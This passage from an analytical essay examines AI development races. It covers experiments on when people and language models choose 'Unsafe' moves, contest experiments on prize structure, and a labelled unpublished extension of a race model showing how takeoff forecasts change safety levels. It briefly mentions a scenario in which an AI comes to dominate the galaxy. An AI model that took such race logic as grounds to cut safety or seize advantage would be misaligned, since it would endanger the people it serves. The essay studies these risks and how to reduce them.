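Attitude to risk did not predict whether participants played Unsafe either. The experiment measured it before the race by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

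The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. In one version of the analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. At those odds, someone who plays Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would play it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than a response to the rival. When the analysis accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect on a participant who had just played Safe falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

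The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is clear only when both players had just played Safe and the analysis also includes their first-round choices. In that case, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely than those behind to play it again. However, playing Unsafe puts people ahead, so the leaders include many who favour it, and this could hide a real effect of falling behind.

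Even a clear effect would have two possible explanations, which the game doesn't separate. A participant who is behind may play Unsafe to catch up, as the laggards in Stafford and colleagues' model do. Or they may have given up on winning and play Unsafe for the extra 1.4 points a round, since the loser can't suffer a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their findings about position and the rival's moves come from exploratory analyses, run after their original hypotheses failed, and don't establish causes.

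### A model of the players' strategies

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start Unsafe and then copy. Strategies that earn more tend to spread by imitation.

If imitation depends strongly on earnings, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99% at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Nearly all of the predicted fall comes between the 60% and 90% risk levels, where people's behaviour did not change. The model fits the data better when imitation barely depends on earnings and players often switch strategies at random. But that much randomness keeps all four strategies common and pulls the predictions towards 50%, so the better fit is weak evidence that people use these strategies.

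The model's prediction for the highest risk level also depends on who suffers the setback. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company does better by losing on purpose. If it starts Safe and then copies the rival, it stays half a step behind and loses, but it earns about 17 points on average, compared with only 7 if it matches the rival from the start and shares the risk of a setback. Coming second would not protect a company in a race where a disaster ruins everyone.

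### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each play the same game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%. Five of the seven models come from OpenAI's and Google's lighter, cheaper lines, although the paper's title describes the models as "frontier".

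Most of the models also varied much less from race to race than people did from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People's sequences included all eleven, but all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, as did 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Opus 5 played Unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk level (10%) and in almost none at the highest (90%). This is extreme but reasonable against a copy of itself, because two companies that always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two that always play Safe at 10% risk and far less at 90%.

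The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, since 60 sequences from one language model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 people. The differences between the language models are more informative, because a simulated race could look safe or reckless depending on which model a researcher chose.

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. In statistical models that Pham and colleagues fitted to predict the next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%.

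Describing the company's executive in the prompt as highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the rate of Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. The rates measured without such a description are therefore a poor guide to how an AI agent would behave under a real company's instructions.

It is also unclear how well the seven language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test only on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its behaviour also depended on the story around the game, even when the rules and payoffs were the same. It never played Unsafe in a story about technology but did so in up to about a third of rounds in other stories.

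### Races with three to five companies

Only the two small OpenAI models played the main races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither language model showed the steady rise in danger as teams are added that the simplest version of the 2013 model predicts.

These results provide little evidence about that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a fixed income each round, and each company gives up 1 point to play Safe. If all of them play Safe, each nets 1 point a round with two companies, a third of a point with three and nothing with four. With five, each loses 0.2 points. Each combination of language model, risk level and number of companies also had only ten races.

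Being behind had no consistent effect on how often GPT-5-nano played Unsafe. Without a description of the executive's attitude to risk, it played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-tolerant executive, it played Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because companies that often play Unsafe are more likely to be in front, which also complicates the human data.

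### Winner-take-all and shared prizes

Both studies always gave the winner 100 points and the loser nothing, so they can't show whether a more exclusive prize causes more risk-taking. They also can't show how people respond to a shared disaster, because the loser never suffers a setback. Some economic experiments vary how a fixed total prize is divided among contestants, but they don't include a choice about safety.

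*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, a set of contests with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student placed 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, and the markers' average score could not exceed 9. A computer then picked one marker at random to set the student's score, and the highest score in the group won the largest prize. A student could avoid all risk by putting every marker on 9, or gamble by putting some on high scores and the rest near zero.

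In the five versions with four players, the prizes always added up to 400 points. The table shows how much risk the students took, measured by the standard deviation of the scores they chose.

| Prizes, from last place to first | Predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
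| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Students took the most risk when the winner took nearly everything. In that case, coming last is no worse than coming second, so players lose little by taking a gamble that usually fails. When only the last player misses out, a safe middling score is usually enough to win a prize. Most of the increase in risk came when the top prize rose from 270 to 370, which raised observed risk from 5.9 to 9.2. Raising the prize from 190 to 270 made no significant difference. Very unequal prizes may therefore produce much less gambling than winner-take-all prizes.

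*Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) found a smaller effect in the same direction. In groups of three, 237 people in Copenhagen could pay to raise their average performance, which the researchers call effort, or to make it more variable. The prizes always totalled 360 Danish crowns. Average spending on variability, on a scale from 0 to 30, was 5.5 when the winner took everything and 3.8 when the top two split the prize equally. It was 4.8 with prizes of 210, 120 and 30 crowns, and 3.9 with prizes of 150, 120 and 90.

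Splitting the prize between the top two reduced gambling but did not significantly reduce effort, which averaged 17.1 instead of 17.5. Effort fell clearly, to 13.8, only when the three prizes were nearly equal. These results mildly support proposals to make second place more valuable.

Two other experiments varied the level of competition. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests with two and eight players and varied how strongly differences in performance affected who won. People were especially likely to take more risk when there were many players and performance mattered more, which suggests that the two factors reinforce each other. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10% of people followed that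 strategy in the first rounds. People took less risk when they had fewer rivals or no longer saw what the winner had done. Competition may therefore encourage more risk than a model of rational teams predicts.

These experiments support one part of the argument about AI races, that exclusive prizes encourage people to gamble. But the gambles differ from cutting safety because a player who fails loses their place in the ranking, while rivals keep their prizes and may move up. In most AI race models, a failure by the winner destroys the prize for everyone. People might be more careful if their failure could ruin others, or less careful because others would bear much of the harm.

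None of these experiments varies the prize in a race where a careless winner can ruin everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han note that experiments on repeated technology races are rare, and cite Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment as an exception. Their own game would need only two changes to test the prize's effect in such a race directly. Some pairs would get a substantial prize for second place, and a setback would wipe out both companies' earnings.

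## Whether publicizing a fast takeoff makes a race less safe

People who expect a fast takeoff often say so in public, and many mean it as a warning. Race models suggest how such a warning could backfire. If it convinces developers that the winner will keep everything, or that a small lead will decide who wins, they will see more to gain from cutting safety. They will then take less care, making a disaster more likely.

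In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. CNAS (2019), a security think tank in Washington, argued that the real danger to each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind in AI, because that perception would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

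Talking about a race is different from predicting a fast takeoff. Two countries can race over ordinary military AI, and someone could expect a fast takeoff in a world with only one developer. Whether a takeoff forecast makes a race more dangerous depends on which beliefs it encourages, whether developers already held them, and what else it achieves.

### Five messages in one forecast

A forecast of a fast takeoff can carry at least five messages, each of which changes a different belief.

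| Message | Belief it changes | Usual effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| It will arrive soon | Time to the finish | Less care |
| It will be abrupt | Decisiveness (m) | Usually less care |
| The winner gets everything | Enmity (e) | Less care |
| It is dangerous | Chance of disaster | More care |
| A rival is close | Gap between the teams | Less care if the race is decisive |

In Han and colleagues' game, an early finish date encourages teams to rush only because the prize then outweighs ordinary income, so a team that expects no large prize has no reason to rush. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that anticipate rapid progress to also believe that decisiveness is high, so a forecaster who talks only about timing may change their beliefs about both.

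An abrupt takeoff can raise or lower decisiveness. It makes a month's lead worth more, so a small gain in speed is more likely to decide the race. But it could also make the winner harder to predict. Bostrom suggests that algorithmic breakthroughs may be "lumpy" and partly random when developers work in secret. If one unexpected idea sets off the takeoff, today's leader can't count on finding it first, and cutting safety to work slightly faster does little to improve a developer's chance of winning. A forecaster who expects an abrupt takeoff should therefore say whether it would come from steadily adding computing power or from a sudden discovery.

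The claim that the winner gets everything needs its own evidence, because a fast takeoff doesn't guarantee it.

A warning about danger can make a disaster seem worse or more likely. If it seems worse, enmity (e) falls, because losing to a safe rival seems less bad by comparison. If it seems more likely, precautions become more valuable. But a team that considers itself safer than its rivals may take the warning as a reason to win the race. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium.

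News that a rival is close matters most in a highly decisive race. When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. With e = 0.6, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.5. If both teams come to believe from new information that the lead is only 0.1, the level drops to 0.17. Evidence that the rival is further behind than both teams thought raises the safety level.

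### How much fear offsets a higher stake

The 2013 model assumes that an AI built with no care is certain to cause a disaster, so it can't be used to weigh the effect of a warning about danger against the effect of a higher stake. The calculation below, an original and unpublished extension of the model, relaxes that assumption.

Suppose the teams believe that a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability d(1 − s). Here d is the believed chance of disaster from an AI built with no care at all. The believed chance that the winner's AI is safe is then

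q = 1 − d(1 − s).

As in the simplest version of the 2013 model, nobody knows any team's capability. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, it wins an extra ε/µ of races. Winning instead of losing is worth eq, so the expected gain is εeq/µ. The cut also adds dε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is dε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when q = µd/(en). Solving for s gives

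s = µ/(en) − (1 − d)/d,

kept between 0 and 1. When d is 1, the last term disappears and the formula is the same as in the 2013 model.

The table gives the results for two teams with µ = 1. The last column shows the actual risk if an AI built with no care would certainly cause a disaster, whatever the teams believe.

| What the teams believe | e | d | Safety level | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
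| Before any forecast | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 60% |
| The stake is higher | 1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 93% |
| The danger is greater | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 | 17% |
| The stake is higher and the danger slightly greater | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The stake is higher and the danger much greater | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

The same forecast can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which belief it changes more. If the forecast raises e from 0.6 to 1, it must also raise d from 0.7 to about 0.91 for the teams to stay as careful as before.

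Greater fear of disaster gives teams two reasons to take more care. They expect each precaution to prevent more disasters, and they value the prize less because they are less sure of surviving to enjoy it. But teams take no care at all when fear is low enough, which means d below about 0.55 with e = 0.6, or below about 0.67 with e = 1. A forecast that raises the stake can't make these teams less careful, and a warning has no effect unless it pushes d past the threshold. If s = 0 stands for the care that makes commercial sense anyway, these teams represent developers who take only that much care.

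A forecast that changes beliefs about decisiveness as well is harder to offset. For two teams that know they are equally capable, the earlier formula, s = 2/(em), becomes

s = 2/(em) − (1 − d)/d.

With m = 4, e = 0.6 and d = 0.7, the safety level is again 0.40. Suppose a forecast convinces both teams that a small lead is more decisive (m = 7) and that the winner gets everything (e = 1). If their fear of disaster doesn't change, they take no care. Even if they become certain that a careless AI would cause a disaster, their safety level is only 0.29.

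A message can also affect a team that doesn't believe it. These examples start from the first row of the table and assume that each team knows what the other believes. If only one team comes to think that the winner gets everything, its safety level falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and its unconvinced rival's falls to 0.28. If only one team instead becomes certain that a careless AI would cause a disaster, its safety level rises to 0.72, and its rival's rises to 0.65 because the rival no longer has to hurry as much to keep up. However, the team that believes this warning sees its chance of winning fall from 50% to 43%.

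### Hype and well-founded forecasts

Emery-Xu and colleagues end their study by advising policymakers to be realistic about how much cutting corners would help them win. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may increase risk unnecessarily if it is not well founded, because it makes a race seem, in their terms, more decisive than it is.

The expert estimates behind their example soon changed. In 2023, they wrote that progress in large language models had produced media hype about the imminent arrival of human-level AI, although experts believed it was still decades away. They relied on a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060. In a larger 2023 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would do so at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues add that estimates of the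 time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) have since fallen quickly, that many people now expect it within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived.

The example also concerns when human-level AI will arrive, while the caution is about how decisive a small lead will be. Experts who expect human-level AI in 2060 could still think that a small lead will decide who builds it, and experts who expect it next year could think the winner is impossible to predict. A survey of arrival dates therefore can't show whether hype about decisiveness is well founded.

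An accurate forecast can also do harm. The teams in these models act on what they believe, so a true belief that the race is decisive leads to the same cuts in safety as a false one. But an accurate forecast lets people prepare for something that will actually happen.

Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities and expected progress has mixed effects. It could help societies prepare, and more accurate forecasts of the risk of losing control of AI could bring more investment in solutions where they are most needed. But in some models, openness could also intensify the race. Bostrom illustrates the danger of a closer race with a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A leader with a year's lead has time to do this, but one with a three-month lead must skip the work or let a rival overtake it. If there are many close rivals, at least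 one will probably be willing to proceed without adequate safeguards.

### Warnings that created competitors

The most direct evidence that publicity changed the AI race is the founding of OpenAI, which added a competitor in response to the idea that the winner might get everything. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, explaining in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Musk wanted to prevent one person or a small group from holding all the power.

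The basic argument about publicity takes the number of teams as given, so it leaves out this effect. In the extended formula, with e = 0.6, d = 0.7 and µ = 1, adding a third team lowers the safety level from 0.40 to 0.13. A new team that promises to share the benefits could make up for this by reducing enmity, but e would have to fall to 0.4 for everyone, and rivals would have to believe the promise. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment to share advanced AI if the developer can reverse it later.

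The best-known statement about the influence of warnings is Sam Altman's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few people took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

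Altman's post is weak evidence, even though he is well placed to know why he helped start OpenAI. He was writing about a prominent critic, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests the post could be read as trolling. It notes that Altman also said Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and that Yudkowsky described crying alone at night after OpenAI was created. A brief post written years after the events also can't establish what would have happened without Yudkowsky.

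Even taken at face value, the remark describes an effect on interest, money and entry, not on how careful the developers were. It is also unclear from the remark which of Yudkowsky's messages persuaded them, since someone can accept both the promise and the warning. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* quotes a December 2022 post in which Altman predicted "scary moments" on the way to AGI but thought the benefits made the challenges well worth overcoming.

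Anthropic is a second case in which concern led people to enter the race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found the company. In the model, a warning reduces risk if it leads existing teams to take more care, but may increase risk if it leads worried people to start another team. The result depends partly on whom the new team displaces. If somebody would have built advanced AI anyway, and founders who had never heard the warnings would have been less careful, attracting worried founders may have made the race safer.

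### Essays, scenarios and calls to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued directly for racing. Transformer reports that the essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China, and that Aschenbrenner soon launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. It is a visible consequence of publicity, but small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres.

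Rendall and colleagues note that in the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The proposal fits Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, but he may not have influenced the commission, which could have reached the same conclusion by watching the industry.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, combines several of the five messages. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it "speculative science fiction" and describes its two endings. In "Slowdown", AI brings enormous benefits after safety regulation, while in "Race" an AI comes to dominate the galaxy. The characters think they must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China, but they also ask whether the two countries could agree to halt research and how anyone would monitor the agreement. Readers could finish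 the scenario convinced either that America must win or that both countries must stop, and counting them would not show which effect was larger.

In 2026, Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a joint pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training. They include some of the strongest believers in a fast takeoff, so their actions count against any simple claim that the belief makes developers reckless. But their actions don't show that forecasts made them careful, since the two companies attributed their pauses to specific incidents and test results.

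University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes AI company leaders who warn publicly about advanced AI and call for stronger regulation, yet still invest billions of dollars in developing it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, doing both need not be hypocritical, because dropping out would not protect a firm from a disaster. Under this model, publicizing the danger does little to slow a single firm, but it may increase support for common rules that would slow all of them.

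These cases support the claim that publicity can attract competitors and money. They provide little evidence about how publicity affected the care that existing developers took, which is what the argument against publicity is mainly about. Better evidence would compare a developer's safety staffing, testing time or release decisions before and after a forecast became influential, and separate the effect of the forecast from that of progress in AI.

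### Race rhetoric in Washington

There is more evidence about governments. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate permanently. Together with the idea of a contest with China, these ideas supported a strategy of restricting Chinese access to advanced chips.

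When President Biden's officials saw the stakes as higher, they responded mainly by trying to slow the rival down with export controls. They did not tell American companies to take less care, and Biden issued an executive order on the safe development of AI. In the 2013 model with public information, a larger lead lets the leader take more care, so effective export controls could make the race safer. But they could also increase hostility, which would make it less safe. The first broad controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so they were not a response to it, though the publication Transformer traces them partly to officials who were already concerned about AGI.

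The Trump administration was divided on whether AGI was imminent, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ...". Yet President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and his 2025 AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance and called for fewer regulatory barriers. The Biden administration took a fast takeoff more seriously and had more safety regulation. The two administrations differed in too many other ways for this to show that takeoff forecasts promote safety, but it does show that race rhetoric doesn't depend on such forecasts.

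Companies also used the rhetoric against regulation before many politicians had heard of a fast takeoff. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer accepts that some people who argue this way believe what they say, while others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. Opponents with a commercial motive would probably have found another argument if nobody had forecast a fast takeoff.

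The claim that the rhetoric is self-fulfilling depends on how China responds. Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. If this is right, American officials who describe an all-out race to AGI are overstating how hard China is racing.

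Such talk could still start a race. In the extended model, when only one team came to believe that the winner gets everything, its rival also took less care. Rhetoric might have this effect in practice. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

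That is one person's remark, and the article isn't fully independent of the earlier warnings about race rhetoric, because it draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 study. Its description of Chinese policy is also open to doubt, because a government can change its priorities quickly or keep an important programme secret. The published plans are evidence of what China is doing, but China might act differently if a takeoff appeared to be starting.

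### The case against keeping quiet

One reply to the argument against publicity is that developers already hold these beliefs, so another essay on the subject is unlikely to tell a leading AI company anything new. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which he said OpenAI could not match without billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Belief in rapid change is also common outside the companies. In the 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

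This reply is weaker for governments and investors. Some American officials have dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and China doesn't treat AGI development as a race in its published plans. A persuasive forecast could change either country's behaviour. Because a government can spend far more than most companies, convincing one government that the winner gets everything might do more harm than repeating the message to every AI laboratory.

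Keeping quiet would also make regulation and agreements harder. Governments have little reason to act quickly against a danger nobody has told them about. If a takeoff were two years away, a law that took three years to pass would be too late, so a forecaster who hid the date would deprive governments of their strongest reason to hurry. In several models, joint restraint is stable only if the teams think the danger is high enough. A warning might therefore make an agreement to stop possible, as well as making each team slightly more careful.

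Critics of the warnings provide some evidence that the warnings influence policy. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for misdirecting their attention by setting up taskforces on frontier AI and drafting risk templates for hypothetical future systems, while protection against present harms, such as surveillance at work, depends on inadequate older laws. If this criticism is accurate, publicity has produced some of the regulation its defenders wanted, but may have set back other goals.

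Concealment also reduces trust. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a respected forecaster expects a fast takeoff. The forecaster never publishes a fast forecast, but when expecting a slow takeoff, publishes that forecast 90% of the time. If readers know this policy and hear nothing, they should conclude that there is an 87% chance the forecaster expects a fast takeoff. They then learn most of what the silence was supposed to hide, but without the warnings, reasons and caveats that a published forecast would have included.

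A policy of silence works better if readers don't know about it, but only until somebody discovers it. After that, readers have reason to doubt everything the forecaster says, including reassurances. The missile gap shows a related problem, in which the Soviet Union's false claims about its strength encouraged an American build-up. Rivals who can't trust published forecasts may assume the worst.

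The same concern applies to exaggerating the danger, which may be tempting because teams in the extended model take more care when they overestimate it. If the true value of d is 0.7 but teams with e = 1 believe it is 1, their safety level is 0.50 instead of 0.07 and the actual risk is 35% instead of 65%. The improvement lasts only as long as the teams believe the claim. Once they learn it was false, they may also dismiss accurate warnings, and their estimate of d could end up lower than before.

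### What a careful communicator could do

A communicator who thinks that developers already believe the forecast but governments do not should focus mainly on how officials will interpret it. Officials need to know when a takeoff might happen, what could go wrong, and what would have to be true for the first country to gain a lasting advantage. Describing only the advantage gives them a reason to race, but a warning that leaves it out does not prepare them for the argument that China will win.

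Telling only selected people is a possible compromise. Bostrom notes that some people would prefer to direct information about AI to audiences they expect to be constructive, while others think the matter too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. But private briefings to governments inform possible competitors, and nobody outside the room can challenge what a company says in them. Altman made his 2017 claim about China to intelligence officials in such a briefing.

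If a forecast is likely to raise the perceived stake more than the fear of disaster, the communicator can separate the claim that AI may improve very quickly from the claim that whoever is first will rule the world. The first doesn't imply the second, which should appear only with its own evidence and a probability. It also helps to describe ways to make losing the race less harmful to the loser. Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even when they lose. A company that forecasts a fast takeoff could counter the higher stake by announcing a binding pledge to share the gains alongside the forecast.

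In a close and decisive race, the most dangerous information may be who is ahead and by how much. A communicator could then withhold detailed comparisons of rivals but still publish safety methods, accident reports and evidence of what goes wrong when developers hurry. If a rival is much further behind than people think, publishing credible evidence of the gap could reduce the pressure to hurry.

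If an agreement to slow down is achievable, secrecy about capabilities may do more harm than good, because competitors need to be able to check on each other and to know that the others take the danger seriously. A company gives useful evidence that it takes the danger seriously when it says publicly that it would stop if its rivals did, especially if it also explains how outsiders could check that it had stopped.

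Many forecasters don't know which of these situations they are in. They can still avoid some harm by giving a range of dates instead of a single year, treating the date, the abruptness and the winner's advantage as separate questions, and saying what evidence would change their minds. Wording matters too, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh explored ways of describing the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration instead of a contest for strategic advantage. A forecaster could, for instance, describe a fast takeoff as a period when every country would face the same danger of losing control. That description is honest only if the forecaster believes it, and it shouldn't hide a real chance that one country would use the technology to dominate the others.
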